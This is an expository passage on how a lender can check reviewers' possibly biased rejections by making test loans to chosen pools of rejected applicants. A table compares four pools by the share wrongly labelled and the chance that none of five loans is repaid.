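A lender could get true labels by making loans to some of the people its reviewers rejected and waiting to see who repays. This is expensive, because many of them really are bad risks, so it matters where the lender looks. In case 1 it could choose from any of these pools:

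| Pool of rejected applicants | People | Wrongly labelled | Chance that none of five random loans is repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with a negative label | 120 | 20 (17%) | 40% |
| Members of Q | 70 | 20 (29%) | 18% |
| Residents of the district | 40 | 20 (50%) | 2% |
| People whose four nearest neighbours all have positive labels, ignoring the district | 20 | 20 (100%) | 0% |

The lender reaches the second row by comparing P with Q, and the third by comparing smaller subgroups. It reaches the last row by comparing similar people, as long as it leaves out the district. It does not have to be sure that leaving out the district is right before it lends. If the reviewers were right about the district, all five borrowers will default and the lender will lose five loans. If even one repays, the reviewers were wrong about at least that person, and the lender has reason to reopen the other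 files.
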